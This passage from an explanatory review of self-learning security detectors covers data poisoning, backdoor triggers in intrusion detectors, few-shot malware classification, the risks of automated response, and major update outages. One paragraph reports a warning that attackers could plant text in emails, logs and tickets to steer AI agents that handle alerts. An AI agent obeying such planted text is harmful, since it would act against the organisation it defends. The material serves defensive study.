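Twelve years after the Abilene experiments, neural networks seemed harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment and keep training while they run. Their programs could generate poisoned records that made an autoencoder miss a later attack, but only if the attack was one of a few types and sizes. On data from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for research, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten of the attacks they considered relevant.

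Part of the reason may be physical, since the water level in a tank has to be consistent with the pumps and valves around it, while an attacker can send junk across a network in almost any pattern. Ten attacks on one plant are also too few to show that autoencoders are generally safe. Kravchik and Shabtai later joined Battista Biggio to analyse further attacks on continually trained neural detectors in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). A larger team including all three published a practical evaluation of such attacks in 2022.

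Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used SWaT data to test a different danger, in which attack records get into the archive of supposedly normal data before training. This can happen because an intruder has altered the archive or because someone has mislabelled a file. The attacker can change the training data but can't touch the data used to set thresholds or the final test data. The researchers trained 11 anomaly detectors only on "normal" records and then added attack records equal to 1–10% of the clean ones. They also tried adding random noise to normal records, which did little harm at the level they tested. The table gives some of the results:

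| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The detectors that were most accurate on clean data often degraded the most when the training data was contaminated. At 1% contamination, the lowest level tested, the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. It scores each new record by its distance from the fifth-closest training record, so five similar attack records in the training data are enough to make the next such attack look normal. The test probably exaggerates this effect, because Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for most detectors. A poisoned training record and a test record could therefore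 come from consecutive moments of the same attack.

PCA did well here after doing badly in the Abilene experiments, but the attacks were different. Rubinstein and colleagues designed their junk traffic to tilt PCA's line, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added ready-made attack records that didn't target any particular method. Their results are therefore a good guide to how careless data handling affects each detector. A skilled attacker who knew a company used PCA could probably do more damage.

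### Poisoned memories and backdoors

Supervised detectors are vulnerable too, and the replay buffers that prevent forgetting give an attacker another target. Ariffin and colleagues assumed that an attacker could write to the buffer but had no access to the model. In one experiment, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%, even when the buffer held only 1% of each class's training records. Because the whole buffer was mislabeled, the experiment doesn't show that a few wrong labels would have the same effect.

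Anyone watching the detector's accuracy would notice such a collapse, but a backdoor is much harder to spot. The attacker adds training records that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger, and are labeled "harmless". The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic, so the attacker can later include it in an attack to get past the detector.

Ariffin and colleagues used the timing between packets as a trigger because attackers can control it. Overall accuracy was still 99.9% with the smallest buffer and 97.8% with the largest. The attacker's success rate was at least 95% in the six cases the researchers could measure properly. In three others, their calculation gave impossible rates of up to 220%, because it could count attacks that were misclassified for reasons other than the latest round of poisoning.

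Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, assumed an attacker with less access, who controls a small part of the training data for a supervised classifier and can't see inside the model. They report that poisoning 0.001% of the data, one record in 100,000, is enough to implant an effective backdoor. "Effective" is generous for password-guessing attacks, where the trigger worked only 28% of the time at that level. It worked 79% of the time at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%, or one record in 20,000.

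Their defence depends on a small set of trusted data. They train a second model on it, then search for the smallest change to each measurement that makes both models accept attacks as harmless. If the suspect model is much easier to fool through one measurement, such as the duration of a connection, that measurement is probably the trigger. The poisoned measurement ranked first in two of the three cases they describe and second in the other.

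They then remove the neurons that respond most to the trigger and retrain the model briefly on clean data. This usually cut the success rate for password guessing to between 1% and 3%, but at the 0.005% poisoning level, 26% of attacks still succeeded.

### Honest change or slow poisoning

Suppose a server's outgoing traffic grows by 15% a week. The server may host a product that is becoming popular, or an intruder may be training the detector to accept large transfers before stealing the customer database. If the volumes are the same, no calculation based on volume alone can tell the two apart. Adapting to the growth prevents repeated false alarms about the product, but it also teaches the detector to treat the theft as normal.

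Little research covers both detectors that retrain themselves and attackers who corrupt the training. Zha and colleagues treat traffic that imitates harmless drift as a threat, but they exclude drift that an attacker creates deliberately. Ozbek and colleagues study contaminated archives, not detectors that update themselves. Most advice on handling both problems therefore rests on reasoning from separate experiments.

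Trusted reference data can at least reveal slow changes. If the detector compares each week with a checked week from before the growth began, traffic is 15% higher after one week and 32% higher after two, which exceeds the 20% limit and triggers an alert. Growth from the popular product would trigger the same alert, so someone has to ask the server's owner what is happening. If the growth is legitimate, someone also has to approve a new reference, or the detector will repeat the alert every week.

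Trusted labelled records can also expose a damaged model before it goes into use. The model with the mislabelled replay buffer and the worst of the contaminated industrial detectors would fail even a small test, but subtler poisoning takes a larger one to detect. At the miss rates from Abilene, a detector tested on 16 attacks would miss an average of 0.6 before poisoning and 3.8 after it, and chance could sometimes hide that difference. With 100 attacks, the averages would be 4 and 24. A backdoored model would probably pass either test, because none of the trusted records would contain the trigger.

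It also matters which model each new one is compared with. If each update makes the detector one point worse and nobody notices the small loss, it will be ten points worse after ten updates. Comparing every new model with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss. The older model may be a poor standard for new kinds of traffic, but it should still do well on the attacks it learned to catch.

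Another precaution is to wait before training on new data. If a company holds back each week's records for a month, its analysts have a month to discover an intrusion and remove the affected records. The delay doesn't help if nobody discovers the intrusion in that time, and it leaves the detector a month behind legitimate changes. In the Wednesday-to-Friday replay, a rule that almost never accepted updates lost nearly all of a 35-point improvement. A long delay could do similar harm when new attacks arrive quickly, though it would matter much less on a stable network.

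Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to roll back to an earlier model. If investigators find that an intruder arrived on 3 March, they need a model from before that date, along with the reference sample, thresholds and replay buffer that went with it. If they restored the model but kept the current buffer, the next update would train on the poisoned records again. They also need to know which records went into each version, so that they can retrain on the clean ones. If they can't date the intrusion, they have to go back to the last version they trust and accept false alarms about everything that has changed since.

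## Learning to recognise a new attack from a few examples

When analysts discover a new kind of malware, they may have only five confirmed samples of it. An ordinary neural network trained on five samples is likely to memorise them, and waiting for hundreds more leaves a company exposed. Meta-learning prepares a model to learn from so few samples by training it on many small tasks made from older attacks.

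Much of this work goes back to two methods from 2017. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a training procedure known as MAML, and Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced prototypical networks. Security researchers adopted both over the next few years. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, describes a project that turned malware's network traffic into greyscale images and classified them with prototypes.

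### Adjusting a model in a few steps

MAML trains on many tasks, each with a support set to learn from and a query set to test the result. One task might be to tell three known malware families apart, with five labelled samples of each family in the support set and 15 others of each in the query set.

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of a neural network. The inner loop adjusts them for one task, $i$, using only the support set:

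$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the errors. The number $\alpha$ sets the step size.

The outer loop then measures how well each adjusted model does on its query set, and changes the original $\theta$ to reduce the total loss:

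$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta'_i)$$

where $\eta$ is another step size. Training repeats both loops over many tasks. The finished $\theta$ is a starting point from which a few steps on a new support set should produce a good model. When analysts find a new family, only the inner loop has to run.

A toy model with a single weight shows that MAML can pick a starting point with a much higher loss before adaptation than ordinary training would. Suppose there are two tasks, with losses $5\theta^2$ and $(\theta-6)^2$, and the inner step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. For simplicity, each task has the same loss on its support and query sets. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses, which gives $\theta = 1$ and a total loss of 30. One inner step from there reduces the total to 16. MAML minimises the total after one inner step, which gives $\theta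 = 6$. The total there is 180 before adaptation, but the step takes the weight to 0 for the first task and the second task needs no change, so the total falls to 0.

MAML's outer loop takes a lot of computation because it calculates a gradient through another gradient. InSecLab's *A Class-incremental and Few-shot learning model for Intrusion detection under Concept drift* (2026) uses a version of MAML that leaves out that calculation, and adds a replay buffer to limit forgetting.

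### Comparing a sample with an average

Prototype methods leave the weights alone when they learn a new class. They rely on an encoder, $f$, a neural network that has learned to turn each file into a short list of numbers, with files from the same family close together. The prototype of a family is the average of its $K$ labelled samples:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i)$$

A new file gets the label of the nearest prototype.

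Suppose the encoder produces two numbers per file, and the five samples of a new family come out as (4, 1), (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 3). Their average is (5, 2). A family that the system already knows has its prototype at (1, 2). When a suspicious file arrives at (4, 3), its squared distance is

$$(4-5)^2 + (3-2)^2 = 2$$

from the new prototype and 10 from the old one, so the system assigns it to the new family.

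However, some prototype is always the nearest. A harmless accounting program that landed at (4, 3) would get the same label, unless the system also had examples of harmless programs near that point. The system can label a file "unknown" if it is too far from every prototype, but this doesn't help with harmless files that land close to one.

### Tests on malware and network traffic

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, tested this approach on Windows malware. They trained an encoder on eight families, with 500 samples of each, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. They then tried it on eight families that it had never trained on. In each trial they averaged a few samples of each new family and classified 15 others. The table shows average accuracy over 600 trials per setting:

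| New families to tell apart | Guessing | 1 sample of each | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 33% | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 65% | 75% | 78% |

Five samples give most of the benefit of 20. But every file in the test was malware, so the results don't show how often the method would flag harmless programs as malware. Guldemir and colleagues did not report other methods' scores on this test.

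The full FARM system must detect that a family is new, which is harder. It flags files that lie too far from every known cluster, waits until at least ten of them form a new cluster, and makes a prototype from that cluster. The average F1 score was 0.85, rising to 0.94 when the researchers retrained the encoder after collecting at least 100 flagged samples. They introduced one new family at a time, which makes clusters easier to find than in a mixed stream of malware.

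FARM did worst on the vobfus family. It flagged only 20% of vobfus files as unfamiliar, and after adaptation the F1 score was 0.60. Vobfus often installs fareit and zbot, two other kinds of malware that were in the training set. When Guldemir and colleagues trained an encoder without those two, vobfus formed a separate cluster. FARM also flagged 32% of newer samples from families it had already been trained on, so a flag doesn't reliably mean the family is new.

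FARM is designed to label its own retraining samples. *SEED* (2026), a study of malware detectors that keep learning, compared labels of this kind with analysts' labels. The analysts' labels gave better results on unseen tasks, although the gap was fairly small on one of the three datasets.

In *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on 10,000 harmless network connections and as few as ten examples of each attack. Their system gives a new connection the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the encoder's output. They compared it with two other neural networks and with a nearest-neighbour search on the original measurements, without the encoder. The table gives averages over ten training samples, each with ten examples per attack. Lycos2017 is a corrected version of CICIDS2017 with more measurements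 and more attack types.

| Method | F1, CICIDS2017 | False positives | F1, Lycos2017 | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encoder and neighbours | 0.876 | 0.03% | 0.780 | 0.15% |
| Neighbours alone | 0.883 | 0.03% | 0.758 | 0.15% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.789 | 2.3% | 0.762 | 1.3% |
| Siamese network (trained on pairs) | 0.631 | 21% | 0.642 | 16% |

With so few examples, the encoder did not improve the F1 score on CICIDS2017 and raised it by about two points on Lycos2017. The ordinary network's CICIDS2017 scores are identical to four decimal places whether it trained on 10 or 160 examples per attack, so that row of results probably contains an error.

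A few labelled examples still helped a lot. When it only had to decide whether a connection was malicious, Wilkie and colleagues' system scored 0.95 on CICIDS2017 with ten examples per attack. An autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic scored 0.84 and produced dozens of times as many false positives.

### How new the "new" attacks were

In Wilkie and colleagues' experiments, "few-shot" means few training examples, and the test used the same attack types as training. The researchers also left out SQL injection and Heartbleed because the recordings contained too few samples of either for a reliable test. That is statistically sensible, but few-shot methods are meant for attacks with very few samples.

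A system that uses MAML isn't necessarily tested on new attacks either. In *MeLeMaD* (2025), every task is to separate malicious files from harmless ones, so a new task can consist of new samples from malware families already seen in training.

FARM's test was stricter because it excluded whole families from training. But all 16 families came from one collection, and a family with a new name can still overlap with old ones, as vobfus does. In a master's thesis on unseen malware families, Shin (2025) found that meta-learning worked well when the measurements were informative but adapted poorly from raw images of the files.

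*Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviews 21 studies, eight of which used meta-learning. The most common setting was five examples per class. On CICIDS2017 alone, F1 scores ranged from 0.673 to 0.995. Meta-learning didn't produce the strongest results, but the studies' settings differed too much to rank the methods reliably. No study trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, so there is almost no evidence of how well these detectors would work on an unfamiliar network.

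### Automatic model selection

People also use "self-learning" for systems that don't meta-learn. Security Point Break's blog post *A Cybersecurity Model That Trains Itself* applied the term to a detector from Yang and Shami's *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025). The paper describes automated machine learning, in which software makes choices an engineer would normally make.

The software rescales the measurements in labelled traffic, creates synthetic examples of rare attacks and selects the most useful measurements. It then searches for good settings for XGBoost and LightGBM, two classifiers built from decision trees. The search method, particle swarm optimisation, treats each combination of settings as a point and moves the points towards the best combinations found so far. It compares combinations by F1 score, confidence and speed.

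Yang and Shami used about 26,800 records from CICIDS2017, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both parts contained the same six attack types. Their best model had an F1 score of 99.77%, against 99.71% for XGBoost at its usual settings. On 5,360 test records, that works out to 12 mistakes instead of 15. The savings in computing are a better argument for the method. XGBoost's training time fell by half, and the LightGBM model shrank from 2.2 to 0.4 megabytes, which matters on a small device.

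This search and MAML's outer loop both adjust how a model learns, but the search uses a single labelled task and produces a classifier for the attacks in that task. To add another attack, someone has to label examples and run the search again. MAML uses many tasks to find a starting point for learning tasks outside the training set. Yang and Shami leave continual learning to future work, so their experiments don't show a detector retraining itself in use.

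A follow-up paper, *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Objective AutoML Framework for Efficient Network Intrusion Detection* (Barzegar, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026), narrows the search with a language model, which receives only summary figures, such as the number of records of each attack. In the longest runs, this cut search time by 34–70%. The search runs offline and only the final classifier goes into use, so a company can test the exact model it will run.

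### Unfamiliar attacks and bad examples

A model that adapts after testing is harder to check. MAML's outer loop chooses $\theta$ for tasks like those in training, but the next attack may be unlike them. An encoder trained to separate eight malware families may discard the measurement that identifies a ninth, and averaging the encodings of five samples can't recover it. MAML can change the encoder's weights, but a few gradient steps from a poor starting point may not be enough.

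Each example also strongly affects the prototype. Suppose that in the worked example, an unrelated file at (21, 3) is included by mistake in place of the sample at (6, 3). The prototype moves from (5, 2) to (8, 2). Its squared distance from the suspicious file at (4, 3) is now 17, so the system assigns the file to the old family. With 500 samples, the same mistake would have moved the prototype by only 0.03.

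An analyst could make this mistake by accident, but an attacker could also cause it by poisoning the examples. Malware authors write the samples that defenders learn from, so they could release a few decoys before the real attack. In experiments on images, *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) found that altering a few training images could greatly change the adapted model's results on images it hadn't seen. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) tested sets of altered images designed to work together. When used against classifiers other than the one they were designed for, these sets did not work significantly better than images altered individually by standard methods. Malware may be harder to manipulate in this way, since an altered program still has to run.

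*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) proposes screening the examples before the model adapts. A similarity check would easily catch the file at (21, 3), but it might also reject a genuine, unusual variant, and it could miss five decoys that resemble one another.

### Testing the adaptation

Suppose a company tests a model with weights $\theta$ in May. In June, analysts supply five samples of a new attack, and the system uses them to update its weights to $\theta'$. The May test didn't cover $\theta'$, and as the toy model showed, scores before adaptation can be a very poor guide to scores afterwards.

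One reply is that the company can instead test the adaptation procedure, as Guldemir and colleagues did with their 600 trials. It can leave some families out of training, let the system adapt to a few samples of each, and measure the result. It can also mislabel some samples on purpose to see how much damage they do.

This is much better than testing only the starting model, but it gives an average over the tested families, and FARM's F1 scores for individual families ranged from 0.60 to 0.98. The confidence intervals for its 600 trials are at most about ±1.3 points, but every trial used the same eight families, so they are little help in predicting performance on a ninth. Even if adaptation had worked on all eight, the failure rate among similar families could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers have no reason to make their next family similar.

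The company can still run some tests on $\theta'$ before using it. It has plenty of ordinary files, so it can count false alarms on a large recent sample, and it can check that the model still recognises old attacks. But it has only five samples of the new attack. It could let the system adapt to four of them and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each one. Even five successes would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%, treating the tests as independent.

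Starting every adaptation from the same tested $\theta$ also helps, because bad examples from one attack then don't affect the next. If the company keeps the old detector running and uses the adapted model only to add alerts, a bad adaptation can cause false alarms or miss the new attack, but it can't hide attacks the old detector catches.

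## Automatic response and the cost of a wrong action

When a detector only sends alerts, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. If software acts on the alarm automatically, the same mistake can lock an employee out or take a server offline. Security tools acted automatically long before any of them could learn which action to choose. A firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, drops connections that break its rules. Antivirus software quarantines suspicious files so they can't run. In both cases, a person has decided in advance what the tool does after a match.

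### A playbook and where it breaks

A playbook links several fixed steps into one response. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that security teams have run playbooks for years. An invented one for a laptop that contacts an address known to belong to attackers might work like this:

1. The network monitor raises an alert with the laptop's network address.
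2. The playbook looks up which laptop has that address and who uses it.
3. It finds the program that made the connection and checks the file against a database of known malware.
4. If the database lists the file and the company's inventory lists the machine as an ordinary laptop, the playbook isolates it, blocking all its traffic except a link to the security team.
5. It opens a case for an analyst and sends the employee a text message.

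If either condition in step 4 fails, the playbook leaves the laptop connected and calls an analyst.

All this might take less than a minute, but each step can go wrong. Laptops often change network addresses, so an out-of-date record could lead the playbook to isolate a colleague's machine. A laptop classed as ordinary may print every shipping label in the warehouse. Malware written that morning won't be in the database, so the response to a real attack has to wait for an analyst. And if the intruder has already stolen the employee's password and moved to another machine, isolating the laptop comes too late, and the playbook has no step to check for this.

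Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, a product announcement, describes playbooks as fixed decision trees that fail when events don't go as expected. SentinelOne was selling an AI alternative, but the criticism is fair. Still, people can test fixed steps thoroughly. For example, a tester can try all four combinations of answers to the two conditions in step 4.

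### When acting is worth the risk

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss that acting prevents if it is, and $C$ the harm of acting if it isn't. Doing nothing costs $pL$ on average and acting costs $(1-p)C$, so it pays to act when

$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The last fraction is the number of false alarms for each true one. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. Acting on every alarm would be worthwhile only if $L$ were more than about 101 times $C$. If isolating a healthy laptop wastes $500 of work, isolating a compromised one would have to prevent more than about $50,500 of damage.

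Sahami and colleagues' threshold for discarding junk email follows the same rule, with $L = 1$ representing the nuisance of seeing one junk message.

$L$ is easy to overestimate. If an analyst would isolate the laptop within ten minutes anyway, $L$ includes only the damage an intruder could do in those ten minutes. Automatic action is therefore worth more at three in the morning than when the whole team is at work. Isolating a compromised laptop also interrupts its owner's work, which reduces $L$.

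Better evidence raises $p$, while a milder action lowers $C$ and usually $L$. Suppose isolation prevents $20,000 of damage per real attack and costs $500 per mistake. Asking the user for a second proof of identity stops half the attacks, so it prevents $10,000 per real attack on average, but a mistake costs $1. The table shows the net benefit per day with three levels of evidence. The reviewer performs like the AI agent in *SIR-Bench*. The second detector is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

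| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Isolate | Ask for proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | −$302,000 | +$98,000 |
| Detector and reviewer | 9.6 | 266 | +$59,000 | +$96,000 |
| Two independent detectors | 9.8 | 1 | +$196,000 | +$98,000 |

With one detector, only the mild action is better than doing nothing. With a reviewer, isolation is also better than doing nothing, but it is still worse than the mild action. The inequality only compares an action with doing nothing, so when several actions are available, the best is the one with the largest value of $pL-(1-p)C$. A company can also combine the two actions by isolating the machine only if the user fails to supply the second proof.

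Slankamenac similarly recommends requiring little or no approval for actions that are limited and easy to undo, such as isolating one machine, and setting tighter limits on the rest. He suggests that a company's leaders might accept that 1–2% of automatic actions are wrong and must be reversed by hand. Acting on every alarm in the example would make 99% of actions wrong, so reaching his figure would require far better evidence than that detector provides.

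Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a milder automatic response that Microsoft introduced in November 2026. Before a company patches a known flaw, the software can restrict the network connections or permissions that an attacker would need to exploit it. It first simulates the restrictions on 90 days of the company's real activity, which gives administrators an estimate of $C$ before they approve anything. During an attack, it can apply restrictions by itself. Administrators can reverse them, and the software removes them once the patch is installed. The simulation should catch conflicts with daily work, but 90 days may not include a yearly task such as closing the accounts.

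### Rare disasters and deliberate triggers

$C$ is an average, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose a wrong isolation normally costs $500, but one in 10,000 stops a factory and costs $20 million. The true average is then about $2,500. A company that has made 200 wrong isolations has a 98% chance of never having stopped a factory, so it would probably estimate $C$ at $500. If a machine controls a patient's treatment, wrongly disconnecting it may do irreversible harm, and an average in dollars is a poor guide to whether software should be allowed to do so. Excluding such machines from automatic isolation is safer than trying to estimate the odds.

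The rule also assumes that the response has no effect on who causes alarms. If a login page locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the usernames of 1,000 employees can lock them all out with 5,000 attempts, without breaking into anything. The alarms are correct, since somebody is attacking the accounts, but the response causes the harm. Similarly, if a firewall blocks any address that sends malicious traffic, an attacker can forge the sender's address for some kinds of traffic and get the firewall to block a supplier or a customer.

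Slankamenac warns of a newer version of this trick. An attacker could plant text in the emails, logs and support tickets that AI agents read when handling alerts, to push an agent towards a particular action. He presents this as a risk and cites no incident.

Milder responses also help. A few seconds' delay after each wrong password slows guessing without locking the owner out for long. A company can also limit how many machines its software may isolate in an hour and send further cases to an analyst. But an attacker who knows the limit could use it up on decoys before starting the real attack.

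### One faulty update on many machines

Adding up costs one alarm at a time also assumes that mistakes happen separately. A thousand wrong isolations are a nuisance when spread over a year, but they can close a company when they happen in the same minute, because backup machines fail along with the ones they are meant to replace, and the same few technicians have to repair them all.

On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to misidentify svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. As The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reports, the software quarantined the file and the computers began restarting repeatedly. The victims included the Kansas City police and about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals. The error affected only computers running one version of Windows XP, at companies that had turned on a scanning option that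 was off by default.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, the company said the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers but refused to say how many machines. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000. One estimate put the repair at 30 minutes of manual work per computer, so repairing 300,000 would take 150,000 hours.

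Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, but this time it cut off the network access the computers needed to download the fix. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that McAfee had to mail software to some customers and offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs. In May 2026, Microsoft's Defender made a similar mistake with much milder results. It quarantined two root certificates, files that Windows uses to check whether websites and programs are genuine. The computers could still receive updates, and iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored the certificates.

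The best-known failure, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, came from a software bug rather than a false alarm. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Between software releases, the company sends out small files of matching rules written by its engineers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. A rule in the July update required a specific match there, which made the program read past the end of the list and crash Windows.

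The tool that checked new rules had missed the problem because it also expected 21 values, and the tests had missed it because they also accepted anything in the last field.

A faulty content update caused the outage, not a self-learning model. CrowdStrike's Falcon software contains machine-learning models, but the company describes the rules in the update as separate from them. A better detector would not have prevented the outage, because the computers crashed before the software had judged whether anything was an attack.

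Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless their administrators could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software had recovered to more than 97% of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that had been repaired.

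A failure at Cloudflare involved a system closer to a self-updating model. Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and one of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, software rebuilds the model's list of features, the traits it uses to make a prediction, and sends it across the network. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which filled the list with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the 200 that the program reading it could handle. The program failed, and visitors saw error pages.

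An older version of the program kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering as good and bad lists alternated. The errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an old list. Automatic updates, which were meant to keep up with attackers, had sent the bad list everywhere before anyone checked it. As with CrowdStrike, the learning itself was not at fault.

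### Staged release

Staged release limits this kind of damage by sending an update to a small group of machines first. CrowdStrike concluded in its root cause analysis that it should have released its rules this way. Under the new procedure, a rule that passes initial tests goes to one group of machines, and the company watches for crashes, surges in false alarms and slow performance. It then either sends the rule to a larger group or withdraws it. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules.

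If the July update had gone to only 1% of the affected machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. As early as 2010, a reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center described giving McAfee updates to a test group before the rest of the company.

A small test group is enough to reveal a crash that affects every machine, but rarer faults require a larger one. If an update breaks one machine in 1,000, a test group of 100 has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while a group of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. The group also has to resemble the other machines. A group of any size would have missed McAfee's error if none of its machines had both the affected version of Windows XP and the optional scanning setting turned on.

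Releasing a change gradually also carries a risk, because machines that haven't received it yet go without the new protection. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change caused another outage, which Cloudflare says affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. If a program can't read a new file, it uses the last one that worked. If that file is also missing, the bot detector lets traffic through unchecked, which keeps websites available but may let in attackers.

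Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) required gradual release and monitoring from the security companies in its partner programme, and CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards. Microsoft also announced a way to send repairs to computers that can't start. A new platform for security products that rely less on the kernel became generally available in November 2026, as Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that companies won't all switch at once and that a product outside the kernel can still crash or apply a bad rule, though the damage should be easier to contain.

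These announcements show that procedures have changed, but they are much weaker evidence that outages have become rarer. In February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage, which it traced to a change made as part of the safety programme (Cloudflare, 2026). The change was an attempt to replace a risky manual task with an automatic one.

Staged release works best when every machine receives the same update. A detector that retrains on each customer's traffic becomes a different model at each company, so a good result at the first hundred companies is weaker evidence that it will work at the next. One bad batch of training data is less likely to disable all of them at once, but each company has to test its own model before letting it act.

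## Agents trained by reward to defend a network

Designers can use reinforcement learning to let an agent work out its own responses, instead of writing out the steps in a playbook. They decide only which actions are available and how many points each outcome is worth. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and might shut down the mail server, so nearly all training happens in simulators.

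### A decision problem with missing information

Researchers describe the task in terms of states, observations, actions and rewards. The state is the complete condition of the network, including every file, every connection and whatever the attacker has done so far. No program could process all of this. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The agent therefore receives an observation, a short list of numbers that summarises what monitoring tools report. It chooses an action, such as restoring a machine from a clean copy, and then receives a reward. In a typical scheme from the same paper, the agent loses 2 points when a machine is compromised, loses 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving everything alone.

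The rule for acting on an alarm in the previous section weighs one decision at a time. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. An agent can therefore learn to accept a small loss now, such as taking a server offline for a while, to prevent a larger one later.

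The main difficulty is that different states of the network can produce the same observation. A server without alerts may be clean, or it may contain an intruder the monitoring tools missed. The best action differs between the two cases, but the agent has to choose without knowing which is true. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

### One step of a CAGE challenge

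The CAGE challenges are public competitions for defence agents, run by a research partnership between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The second, CAGE 2, simulates a company network of 13 machines. The attacker starts on one of five user machines, has to get through a group of enterprise servers, and tries to disrupt an operational server that runs a critical service.

When an attacker breaks into an enterprise server, the simulated monitoring in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) detects it 95% of the time. The agent observes the network as 52 bits, four for each machine, and if the break-in is detected, the bits for that server change to indicate an attack. The agent then picks one of 145 actions. It can analyse the server for malware, remove malicious programs,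 restore the server, or set up a decoy service elsewhere that raises an alert if the attacker tries to break into it.

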